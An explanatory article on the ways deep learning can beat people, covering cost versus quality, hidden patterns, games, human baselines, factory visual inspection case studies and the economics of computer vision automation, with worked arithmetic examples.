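# Where deep learning outperforms humans: cheaper work, hidden patterns and games

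## Three ways a learned system can beat people

In deep learning, engineers build a computer program by fitting a neural network, a large mathematical function arranged in many layers, to data. They adjust the network's parameters to reduce its error. Since the early 2010s, programs built this way have learned to recognise images, read medical scans, translate text and play board games, and they beat people at a number of these tasks. What counts as beating people varies. A camera system that replaces a factory inspector may be cheaper but no more accurate, while a Go program can play better than any professional.

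Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, sorted the cases into three types. Jobst Landgrebe was then at Cognotekt, a company in Cologne, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo; their paper came out as a preprint in March 2019 and later in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. The types are:

- Higher efficiency than people, in repetitive processes of narrow scope whose data go easily into digital form. Their example is complex industrial automation.
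- Higher effectiveness than people, in what they call "hypothesis-based pattern identification". Their example is a network that linked patterns in the retina to risk factors for heart disease.
- Both at once, in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Their examples are Go, first-person shooter games and other tasks that engineers can frame like games.

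Landgrebe and Smith regard all three situations as highly restrictive and make a near-term forecast for each. They hold that none of them arises with natural language.

### Cost and quality

Landgrebe and Smith define the terms in a footnote. Increasing efficiency means reducing the cost of producing a unit, and increasing effectiveness means achieving higher quality per unit. Let c be the cost of one unit of output and q its quality, with H for the human and M for the machine. The machine is more efficient if c(M) < c(H), and more effective if q(M) > q(H). The two conditions are independent, so a machine that costs a tenth as much as a person and does the job badly still counts as more efficient. Landgrebe and Smith presumably meant machines that do the job tolerably well, but the definition doesn't require this.

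An invented example shows why this matters. A water company has 10,000 handwritten meter cards and wants the readings in its database.

| | Cost per card | Cards read correctly | Cost of 10,000 cards | Wrong readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | €0.20 | 99% | €2,000 | 100 |
| Machine | €0.01 | 96% | €100 | 400 |

The machine is twenty times cheaper and makes four times as many mistakes. Whether the company should buy it depends on a figure missing from the table, the cost L of a wrong reading. Counting mistakes, each card costs c + (1 − q)L. The machine saves 19 cents a card and adds three mistakes per hundred cards, so it comes out ahead as long as L is below 0.19 / 0.03, or about €6.33. Suppose customers notice wrong bills and each correction costs €2. Then the machine's total is €900 against the clerk's €2,200. If each mistake costs €20 in disputes and refunds, the machine's total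 is €8,100 and the clerk's is €4,000. "The machine outperforms the clerk" is true of cost and false of quality, and a reader who has only one of the two numbers cannot work out which machine to buy, or whether to buy one at all. (A single q is already a simplification. In medicine a missed tumour and a false alarm are both errors, and they do very different harm.)

Discussions of where deep learning outperforms humans can easily leave out cost. *Less (Data) Is More* (Greco, Polonioli and Tagliabue, 2019) summarised the taxonomy in one sentence the year the taxonomy appeared, including the patterns and games but omitting cheap repetitive work, perhaps because "outperform" suggests doing something better rather than more cheaply.

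Landgrebe and Smith report times and error rates for their own system, which checks repair bills for car glass. An expert in car mechanics needs seven to ten minutes per bill, while the software needs 250 milliseconds. Its error rate is below 0.3%, against 0.5% for the best human. If time can stand in for cost, the software beats people on both cost and accuracy without involving a game or reinforcement learning. The case does not refute the taxonomy, since the software combines learned models with hand-written logic and passes the bills it cannot process to a person, which also lowers its error rate. But it suggests that the link between games and winning on both counts is a generalisation from examples and does not follow from the definitions.

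### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output f(x). In each layer, units multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable weights, add the products, apply a fixed function to the sum and pass the result on. The weights are the network's parameters, usually written together as θ, and a large network has millions or billions of them.

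In supervised learning the engineer has a set of examples that pair an input with the desired output, or label. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard recipe. Choose a loss function that measures how far an output lies from its label, commonly the squared difference. Average the loss over all the examples to get E(θ). Then change the parameters repeatedly by the rule

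θ(new) = θ(old) − τ ∇E(θ(old))

where the gradient ∇E is the direction in which the error grows fastest and τ is a small step size. This is gradient descent.

A network with one parameter, f(x) = θx, is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the only example has input 2 and label 6, and θ starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves θ to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the error is 0.64. One more step moves θ to 2.92 and reduces the error to about 0.03. Real training updates all the parameters together. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient efficiently, and each step usually uses a random sample of the examples because going through all of them at every step would take too long.

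Reinforcement learning does not need labels. The system, or agent, takes a series of actions and receives a reward, for instance +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. It is not told which move was right on any given turn. Training makes the actions that tended to precede high rewards more probable. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning requires only a score, not the known target that supervised learning needs.

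### What the data must be like

Landgrebe and Smith list four conditions for a usable application of deep learning. There must be examples that pair inputs with outputs, and these must be digital, consistent enough that similar inputs lead to similar outputs, and abundant enough to represent most of the variation that will occur in use.

The spam filter meets all four. Developers collected millions of emails that recipients had marked as spam or as valid, and email is already digital. The marks are consistent because email users have a motive to become good at spotting spam. Predicting the oil price fails on consistency. Developers could pair any amount of digital news about wars, elections and growth rates with the price of Brent crude. But in Landgrebe and Smith's view, these events bear no consistent relation to the price, so more data of the same sort would not give a model a stable pattern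 to fit.

People and networks differ most visibly in how many examples they need to learn. Greco and colleagues point out that a person needs a few examples to recognise an email offering cheap Viagra as spam, whereas a learning system needs millions. Researchers say a learner has higher sample efficiency when it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill.

Games meet the conditions almost by design. The board is easy to digitise, the rules stay the same between matches, and the program can produce as many new positions as its computing time allows. Landgrebe and Smith complain that deep networks learn only the narrow correlations in an annotated data set, but they exempt game-like situations, where a program can generate its own training material. This ability partly explains why games are a separate type.

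Even a model that met all four conditions on the day of its release may stop meeting them because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. This happens to a spam filter when a new style of spam appears, not with every new email. Landgrebe and Smith write that a model will fail on such inputs and, worse, will give its user no warning, which is why spam filters need retraining so often. "Will fail" is stronger than the general argument supports, since a small shift may do little harm, but the lack of warning is a serious problem for anyone who relies on last year's test score.

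### Where the right answers come from

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, whether people assign the labels or a program generates them, as *The New Associationism* (2026) observes. But the labels determine what the model comes to resemble. Suppose a hospital trains a network on knee X-rays. If the label is a radiologist's grade, a perfect score means perfect agreement with the radiologist. If the label is whether the patient needed a new knee within five years, the network can use anything in the image that predicts the operation, including features no radiologist has thought to grade.

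Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the same argument about games in KDnuggets' *Interview with Rich Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A system that learns from an expert's "correct" moves cannot become more skilful than the expert. Wins and losses are less informative, but they are plentiful, and a system that learns from them is not limited by a supervisor's skill. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applies the argument to language models. A person often decides the reward by judging an answer before anyone has acted on it, and a system rewarded this way cannot discover strategies that the judge fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would rather reward a health assistant for changes in its user's resting heart rate than for advice that an expert likes.

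The retinal study used supervised learning and the game-playing systems used reinforcement learning, but both had targets that did not depend on anyone's opinion about the right answer. A supervised system can surpass experts if it learns from measured outcomes, while a reinforcement learner can still be limited by human raters. The division between supervised and reinforcement learning therefore does not exactly match the division between systems that human judgment limits and those that can exceed it.

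Human labels cause problems in testing as well as in training. In *Position*, a paper on medical AI, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue that treating human opinion as the truth makes it hard to build a system that outperforms every expert, or even to recognise one. If a doctor's judgment is the answer key, the system is marked wrong whenever it is right and the doctor is wrong.

This is only a tendency, and there are two known ways around it. One, described by Landgrebe and Smith, is to choose the training examples. In their illustration, a developer who wants a self-driving car to drive well can train it on mature women and leave out teenage boys. Developers can also have experts check the labels first. Such a model can surpass the average person because it isn't trained on average performance. Landgrebe and Smith then move rather quickly to the claim that networks trained with such strategies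 can outperform "even the strongest human performance". Selection alone explains how a model might come to drive like a good driver, but not how it would drive better than all of them.

Averaging can supply part of that. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a set rating. The networks received no reward for winning. Those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached about 1500, provided they nearly always played the move they predicted as most probable. A network that instead picks moves in proportion to their probability reproduces the players' blunders along with their good moves. *Transcendence* proves that, in an idealised setting, a perfect imitator that picks moves this way can never surpass the best player it imitates.

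Picking the most probable move amounts to taking a vote. If three players each choose correctly between two moves 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) stresses that the method works when the experts' errors are uncorrelated, since a mistake that everybody makes wins the vote. The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. They tested against Stockfish, a standard chess program, and the lowest setting they used also plays at about 1500. Human examples can therefore produce a model somewhat better than the humans who made them, but the very large margins in chess and Go came from systems that learned from the results of games.

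### Compared with whom

Every claim that a machine beats people has a human baseline, which is the group of people researchers compare the system with and the conditions those people worked under. The clerk's 99% accuracy in the meter-card example was an invented figure, but in a real study researchers have to find people and measure their accuracy.

Researchers have not always measured human performance carefully. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a study that reported better-than-human image classification based on a single human annotator. They ask researchers to report how many people took part and how expert they were, to give people and machines matching trials, and to allow for fatigue, which affects only the people. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in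 Today's NLU?*, found similar problems in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which systems had overtaken the human score. On one test, the systems answered the full test set, while the human score came from only 100 questions, about 3% of it. On another, the human workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which may have affected how carefully they read.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, used a demanding human baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing and time budgets, and only the best human attempt counted. The same machine could easily beat a baseline set by crowdworkers and lose to this one. Sometimes nobody knows who the best human is. Garry Kasparov was plainly the person to beat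 at chess in 1997, but *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) notes that it is unclear who the world's best evaluator of new businesses would be or how one would identify them.

Comparing a model with people is harder for hidden patterns, because often no person does the task at all. Doctors measure a patient's blood pressure with a cuff rather than estimating it from a photograph of the eye. The inequality then has no value for q(H), so researchers compare the model with an existing formula, such as one that predicts heart attacks from age, smoking and cholesterol, or only with chance.

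The usual measure in such studies is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two sick patients risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only the ranking, not the score above which a doctor should treat a patient or how many false alarms that cutoff would produce.

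When researchers test people on one of these unfamiliar tasks, people can do little better than guess. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, two radiologists tried to predict from scans and clinical data which patients' arthritis would get worse over the next twelve months. Their AUCs were 0.58 and 0.60, and both said that for most pairs their choice was virtually random. A model that scores higher does something useful, but its score doesn't show that it is better than radiologists at their usual work.

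None of these measures captures general capability, the ability to do well across many tasks, including ones the system wasn't trained on. Cost, quality and AUC are each measured on a particular task, and a machine that read every meter card correctly might still be unable to read the address on the envelope. Measuring more tasks helps only up to a point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how people define artificial general intelligence, argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims general capability usually chose the tasks.

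## Inspecting products on an assembly line

Landgrebe and Smith give "complex industrial automation" as their example of cheap repetitive work. That category is broad, so this section looks at visual inspection, a narrow task on which researchers have measured human error rates for decades. An inspector looks at each product, or a photograph of it, and accepts or rejects it. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) divides the job into searching for a flaw and deciding whether it matters, and describes the search as the part people do less well. Inspectors can make a miss, which lets a defective product through, or a false alarm, which rejects a good one.

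### How well people inspect

See and Drury's team give a typical error rate of 20% to 30% for complex inspection tasks, and about one in a thousand for the simplest accept-or-reject judgments. The 20% to 30% figure dates from 1975, but newer measurements are similar. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See tested 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex on 140 parts with eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above an industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the good ones, which makes the 85% less impressive, because inspectors can catch more defects by rejecting more parts overall.

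Inspectors also get tired. See and colleagues cite a recommendation to limit continuous inspection to two hours, because attention declines. Bad lighting makes the fatigue worse. *Monitoring Visual Fatigue*, a study of pharmaceutical packing, found one production line where the light often fell below the level recommended for precise visual work.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, as defects are in a good factory. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 such comparisons in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The main cause is a shift in the decision threshold. People can still tell targets from other things, but they want more evidence before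 they report one. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern as novices. If a network's threshold is fixed, its miss rate on a given kind of defect stays the same however rare the defect is.

### How a network inspects

The direct method is supervised learning, in which engineers photograph good and defective products, label the pictures and train a classifier on them. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek et al., 2024) describes a classifier that checks the print on wooden popsicle sticks. Its developers had 700 pictures of good sticks and 512 of bad ones. If they had photographed all the bad sticks under a different lamp, the network could have learned to recognise the lamp instead of the defects. A pattern like this, which predicts the label for a reason unrelated to the task, is called a shortcut.

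A well-run factory makes few defective products, so there are few pictures of defects to train a classifier on. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, studied print defects in Philips electric shavers. They started with 50 real pictures of three defect types and used an image generator to make 500 more of each type. With 500 training pictures per type, most of them synthetic, their better classifier identified the right defect in 20 of 24 test pictures (83%), up from 16 (67%) with 50 per type.

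Anomaly detection avoids the shortage by learning only from good products and flagging whatever differs from them. A well-known method is PatchCore, from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021). Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, use a simple version of it. A network already trained on everyday photographs converts a picture of a part into 784 patches. Each patch is a list of 1,536 numbers describing the texture and shape around one spot. The program does this for the good parts, typically a few hundred, and stores 1% of the patches in a memory bank. When a new part arrives, the program finds the nine stored patches closest to each new patch p and averages the nine distances to get d(p). The score of the part is the largest of these averages:

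s = max d(p)

Suppose a patch on a scratch lies 2.1 from its neighbours and the other 783 patches all lie within 0.5. The part's score s is 2.1, so the hundreds of ordinary patches don't mask a small flaw. The program rejects the part if s reaches a threshold, which Abbas and colleagues set so that 90% of the good training pictures fall below it. The program doesn't need to be shown a scratch, but it can't name the defect, and a harmless reflection may score as high as a crack.

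The best version of PatchCore reached an AUC of 99.6% on MVTec AD, a standard benchmark with 15 categories of object and texture, and the simple version reached 93.4%. Abbas and colleagues estimate that even the best version would misclassify 200 of 50,000 pictures a day. They treat the AUC as accuracy, but the number of mistakes depends on the threshold for flagging a defect.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

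*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Fifty-six workers took part, but the researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each worker had up to 35 minutes to judge the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a missing, wrong or faulty component.

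All the workers saw a reference picture of a faultless board and an AI model's quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting the suspicious areas. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved. The mistakes in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

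| | Defects caught | Balanced accuracy | Mistakes in 200 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with score only | 82.0% | 88.6% | about 13 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.3% | about 3 |
| Model alone | 92.9% | 95.6% | 5 |

Workers who saw only the model's score would have done better if they had always followed it. They overruled about 6.5% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 1.4% for workers who also saw a heatmap. In the heatmap group, 73% of workers outperformed the model, and the group took no longer than the score-only group, at about five seconds a board. However, the heatmap group's margin over the model was small, and the model made only five mistakes for them to correct.

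Because every worker saw the score, the experiment has no unaided human baseline. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022) includes one for aircraft engine blades. Fifty people from the industry were right 76.2% of the time on photographs of removed blades and 63.8% on pictures taken inside the engine, and they beat the inspection software on both. This is weak evidence against deep learning, because the program for removed blades used hand-designed image processing and the program for pictures inside the engine was a commercial deep-learning prototype tested on 20 images. A 3D scanner beat people at inspecting physical blades but was much slower.

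### Ten thousand parts

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, 1% of them defective, and inspects them with a model that has the same error rates as the one at Siemens. That model missed 2 of 28 defective boards and rejected 3 of 172 good ones. A human inspector, by comparison, misses 20% of defects, in line with the industry average, and rejects 1% of good parts, which is an invented figure. A missed defect costs €300 in repairs and a wrongly rejected part costs €10. The table excludes wages and the cost of building the system.

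| | Defects missed, of 100 | Good parts rejected, of 9,900 | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 | 173 | €3,830 |
| Inspector | 20 | 99 | €6,990 |

The model misses 13 fewer defects but rejects 74 more good parts, so its mistakes cost less overall if a miss is more than about six times as expensive as a false alarm. That may not be true for a smudged logo on a popsicle stick, but it probably is for car parts. Abbas and colleagues report that carmakers paid $51 billion in warranty claims in 2023 and that a defect costs more the later it is found.

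The model rejects 266 parts, and almost two thirds of them are good. At Siemens, 26 of the model's 29 rejections were correct. The error rates are the same in both cases, but Siemens showed its workers about six good boards for every defective one, and here there are 99 good parts for every defective one. A test set with a larger share of defects than the assembly line therefore makes a detector's rejections look more reliable than they will be on the line.

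The factory could have someone recheck the rejected parts instead of scrapping them. At five seconds each, this would take 22 minutes, compared with nearly 14 hours for all 10,000. But a checker who still misses a fifth of defects would pass 19 of the 93 that the model caught, so 26 defective parts would leave the factory in total, more than if the inspector had worked alone. The real result should probably be better, because defects are no longer rare among the rejected parts, where they make up a third, and a heatmap can show the checker where to look.

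### Cooker hoods at Silverline

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on a working assembly line at Silverline, a kitchen-appliance maker in Turkey. One network uses security camera footage to track each cooker hood along the conveyor. When a hood stops in front of a robot arm for more than three seconds, the arm moves a second camera over the hood's glass and metal surfaces, and another network marks suspected defects on the operator's screen.

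The system detected and tracked the hoods with close to 100% accuracy. This is easier than finding defects because the hoods are black or white and the camera doesn't move. The defect detector was correct about 85% of the time. Most of its mistakes were false alarms on white hoods, where the lit button icons on the control panel looked like surface flaws.

In the pilot, the time to check a hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, the station needed one operator instead of three, and operators looked at the component 82% fewer times. They also reported less mental strain. A second robot took over some of the functional tests, so the cameras probably account for only part of the saving in time and staff.

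The pilot is evidence of higher efficiency, in Landgrebe and Smith's terms, but whether inspection also became more effective is unclear because Ünal and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the operators before the change. They consider 85% acceptable because an operator checks every flagged region. This check catches false alarms but not defects the detector fails to flag, and the operator now looks at the hood much less often. See and colleagues warn that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive monitor whose attention slips more easily. Several Silverline operators said they felt less engaged and were wary of leaving decisions about quality to the AI.

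### Why accuracy decays

Before release, the popsicle-stick classifier and a similar one for glass bottles had F1 scores of about 93%. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught. Abbassi and colleagues then chose periods when the classifiers were failing on the production line, and measured scores of 45.7% for the sticks and 76.6% for the bottles. These figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to an ordinary week.

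The causes were ordinary. A slightly damaged ink dispenser began to smudge the print on the sticks, and the training pictures contained faded and off-centre prints but no smudges. In the bottle plant, the camera's exposure did not suit the ambient light, and a new defect appeared, an open mark in the body of the bottle. The classifier did little better than chance on this defect.

Researchers have tested the effects of lighting most systematically. MVTec, a machine-vision company, published a harder benchmark, MVTec AD 2, with pictures of good parts for training and test pictures taken under changed lighting. One leading detector lost 51.1% of its score for locating defects when the lighting varied, according to *SuperAD* (2025). *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of a newer detector and found smaller drops, mostly of a few percentage points and at worst about nine, though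 some of these comparisons used as few as four normal pictures. Popular detectors' scores also fell by 1.7 to 16 points when *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in the original MVTec pictures with random textures, leaving the objects and their defects unchanged.

The bottle classifier supports Landgrebe and Smith's complaint that a model gives no warning when its inputs change. Abbassi and colleagues tried to screen out its mistakes by discarding predictions with low confidence scores. Wrong predictions still passed this screen for 3.8% of all pictures in the original test data and 30.5% in production.

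### Retraining and asking a person

The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on recent pictures, although for the sticks someone could also repair the ink dispenser. The new pictures need labels, and the easiest to get are the classifier's own predictions. Retraining on these lowered the production score for the bottles from 76.6% to 71.4%, and the score on the original pictures from 93.3% to 80.2%, because the classifier was learning from its own mistakes. Abbassi and colleagues then kept only confident predictions on pictures that resembled the original data. Retraining on those raised the production score to 79.1% for the bottles and 59.7% for the sticks, still well below the 90% that the engineers had required before they would try a classifier in production. A filter that removes unfamiliar pictures also removes most pictures of a new defect, so a person still has to label those.

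Memory banks are easier to correct. When a good part sets off a false alarm, an operator marks it as normal and the program adds its patches to the bank, without retraining. Abbas and colleagues started with banks built from only ten good parts. Corrections closed a median of 66% of the performance gap to a bank built from the full training set, and they helped significantly in 12 of 15 categories. However, the operator was simulated and always gave the right answer, while a tired person would make mistakes. The method also does little to fix missed defects, since deleting patches that resembled a missed defect had almost no effect.

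In the Philips design, an anomaly detector trained on 50 good shavers first accepts whatever looks normal. A classifier then names the defect on each remaining shaver and estimates its own uncertainty, and a person judges the shavers it is unsure about. This makes economic sense if few shavers need a person's judgment and the uncertainty estimate is high when the classifier is wrong. The bottle classifier's confidence scores did not meet the second condition, and Sapoutzoglou and colleagues have not yet tested their whole system on an assembly line. A defective shaver that the anomaly detector accepts also never reaches the classifier or the person.

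### The factory's share of the work

Silverline's engineers retrained their detector to cope with glare. They also added some lights and moved others, fitted a polarising lens, and repositioned the camera platform so that the arm could reach every surface. A factory can meet Landgrebe and Smith's conditions on data partly by removing variation in what the camera sees. Developers of a spam filter cannot do the same, because they do not control how spammers write.

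Good inspection results are therefore evidence of reliable skill in a controlled setting, but not of general capability. The people who run the factory create much of that control and have to maintain it. Even a small change in the same product, such as a smudge in place of a faded letter, made the popsicle-stick classifier fail.

The pattern of adoption fits this reading. Oyekan, Quantrill and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Deep Neural Networks to automate visual verification of manual bracket installations*, write that automated inspection is common in factories that make large numbers of nearly identical things, but not yet in aircraft assembly, where workers glue brackets inside the cramped space of a wing and check them by eye. Oyekan and colleagues wanted to train a network to check the brackets but found no public collection of pictures of installed brackets, so they built replicas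 out of Lego and used Play-Doh for the glue.

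## When a vision system is cheaper than a worker

Whether a machine is more efficient in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, with a lower cost per unit, depends partly on how many units there are. A factory that makes a million identical parts can spread the cost of an inspection system over far more units than an aircraft maker with a few brackets of each kind. In the meter-card example, the machine saved 19 cents a card, or €1,900 on 10,000 cards. If the water company had needed to pay a developer €5,000 to build it, the clerk would have been cheaper for those cards.

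*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often a computer vision system would be cheaper than a worker. The group, based mostly at MIT, compared the cost of computer vision with the wages US businesses pay for visual work. They did not count the systems that firms have installed.

### What a system costs

Svanberg and colleagues started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, which lists nearly 20,000 tasks. Working largely by hand, they picked out 420 that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products for damage or reading X-rays. They left out driving because it needs complex machinery besides the vision system.

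To find out how accurate a system would have to be, the researchers used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people who said they knew the job. They asked how high a worker's error rate could be before the employer gave the task to someone else. They got about nine answers per task, and the average required accuracy was 92%.

In simplified form, the costs over a system's life are:

machine: F + D(a) + nR

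people: nwt

F is the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the system. D(a) is the cost of the data and training needed to reach accuracy a. R is the cost of running the system in place of one worker, n is the number of workers who do the task, w is a worker's pay and t is the share of working time the task takes. Svanberg and colleagues assume the system lasts five years and discount future costs and savings by 5% a year.

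D(a), the number of training pictures needed to reach accuracy a, rises very steeply. Under the formula, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many pictures. The formula is based on data only up to 95% accuracy, and about 40% of the tasks need more than that, so the costs for those tasks are extrapolated.

Running the system is cheap by comparison. Svanberg and colleagues assume that computing costs 40 cents for each hour of human work replaced. They consider this an overestimate, since the processor could classify about 50 million pictures in an hour.

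The two totals are equal when the number of workers reaches

n* = (F + D(a)) / (wt − R)

This is the minimum viable scale. Below it, people are cheaper, and above it, the machine is.

### A bakery with five bakers

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery where five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera system that took over the checking would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or about $14,000 a year.

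By their formula, the computing would cost about $240 a year, a sixtieth of the cost of the bakers' time. But they put F at $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, so maintenance alone costs far more than the bakery could save. Over five years, the engineering costs about $2.87 million and the savings are about $65,000. Even with free training data, a bakery would need roughly 220 bakers for the system to break even. Two of the researchers note in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* that the economics look much better for an industrial bakery.

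Most American workplaces are more like the small bakery. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate tasks that make up 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of all pay. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

The engineering cost is the weakest part of the estimate. Svanberg and colleagues took it from a single IBM project, which forecast demand from past figures and did not involve vision, and applied it to every task. When they varied one cost assumption at a time, including cutting engineering to a fifth of its original cost, the share rose to 33% at most. In a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and two part-time engineers, it reached 49%. Even in that case, the bakery would need about 55 bakers for the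 system to be cheaper.

The share of visual work worth automating grows slowly as systems get cheaper, because the value of a task varies so much between firms. Visual work ranges from tasks that aren't worth a $1,000 system to tasks that would justify a $100 million one, so each tenfold drop in price makes only part of the remaining work worth automating.

### Automating part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues gave firms two choices, to replace people on a task or to leave the task to them. Martin Fleming, one of the researchers, argues in MIT IDE's *Automation Is Not a Switch* that automation is better seen as a spectrum. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a paper Fleming co-wrote, turn this into a cost model. If W is what a firm now pays people to do a task, its cost with a vision system is

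W(1 − v r(a)) + K(a)

Here v is the share of the task that is visual, r(a) is the share of that visual work that a system of accuracy a saves, and K(a) is the cost of the system. The firm chooses the accuracy that minimizes the total cost. Sometimes that accuracy meets the job's standard, and the system does all the visual work. Often it falls short and people do the rest, which is partial automation. If every possible system costs more than it saves, the firm doesn't buy one and its workers continue to do the whole task.

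To estimate K(a), Li and colleagues adapted an image network to new classification tasks in 80 settings, varying the number of categories, the amount of data, the length of training and the size of the network. To estimate r(a), they used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A worker who has to sort a picture into one of k equally likely categories starts with an uncertainty of ln k, which is 0.693 for a yes-or-no inspection. The uncertainty that remains after the system has looked at the picture is its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. The share of labour saved is the share of the necessary reduction in uncertainty that the system achieves:

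r = (H(task) − H(AI)) / (H(task) − H(required))

Suppose a system always gives the right verdict a probability of 80%, and the job requires the equivalent of 90%. The losses are 0.223 and 0.105, so r is 0.470 / 0.588, or 80%. The worker would need only a fifth of the time the visual work used to take.

That last step is doubtful. Li and colleagues base it on experiments in which people took longer to choose or read as uncertainty grew. But an inspector with a good hint still has to look at the part, and the Siemens workers who saw a heatmap became more accurate but not faster. Partial automation could save less in practice than the formula implies.

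The diminishing returns are easier to believe. For a yes-or-no task, Li and colleagues calculate that a small system saves 80% of the visual labour. Using four times as much data and a hundred times as much training computation raises this to 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raises the saving from 35% to 75%. A firm with a simple task may therefore reasonably use the small system and keep some workers.

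The number of categories also affects how much work an occupation could hand over to vision systems. If firms in the same industry shared their systems, airport security screeners could hand over 24% of their working time, which is nearly all of their visual work. Most of their tasks involve ten categories or fewer. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks such as identifying species, with more than 250 categories. They could hand over only 6% of their time, and could not hand over any task completely.

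Li and colleagues find that if each firm has to build its own system, 10.8% of the pay for visual work is worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

### Why 23% and 11% are not a trend

Li and colleagues changed the model, so the difference between the two estimates, published two years apart, doesn't necessarily mean that vision systems are becoming less attractive.

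| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy required | The worst a qualified worker could have | Typical for workers |
| Labour counted | The whole of each vision task | Only the visual share |
| Choices | Replace people or don't | Any degree of automation |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Cost to build | $1.77 million | $2.14 million |
| Worth automating if each firm builds its own | 23% | 10.8% |
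| Worth automating with one system for the whole economy | 88% | 99.6% |

The newer estimate assumes a higher standard of accuracy, a narrower count of labour, more retraining and more expensive engineers, all of which lower it. It also includes partial automation, which raises it by giving firms another option. The 23% is most comparable to the 2.4% for full automation, but the roughly 90% drop between them does not show that vision systems became that much less attractive in two years.

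Many of the newer model's inputs are also old. The higher building cost comes from the same IBM project, adjusted for inflation, and the price of computing is the one Svanberg and colleagues used. Li and colleagues got their accuracy requirements by surveying 3,778 "domain experts" in 2023. These were Prolific users with at least two years' work experience who said they were familiar with the occupation. Such people know the work but may have only a vague idea of how often they make mistakes, as Svanberg and colleagues concede about their own survey. The 10.8% is best read as a second estimate for roughly the same period, under stricter assumptions. Under both estimates, most visual work stays with people when every firm builds its own system.

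### One system for many firms

The bottom row of the table differs so much because a shared system spreads the cost of building it over many more workers. Li and colleagues find that nearly all of the gain comes from sharing within an industry, which already makes 96.7% of visual work, measured by pay, worth automating. Even if the whole economy shared one system, the work worth automating would account for less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

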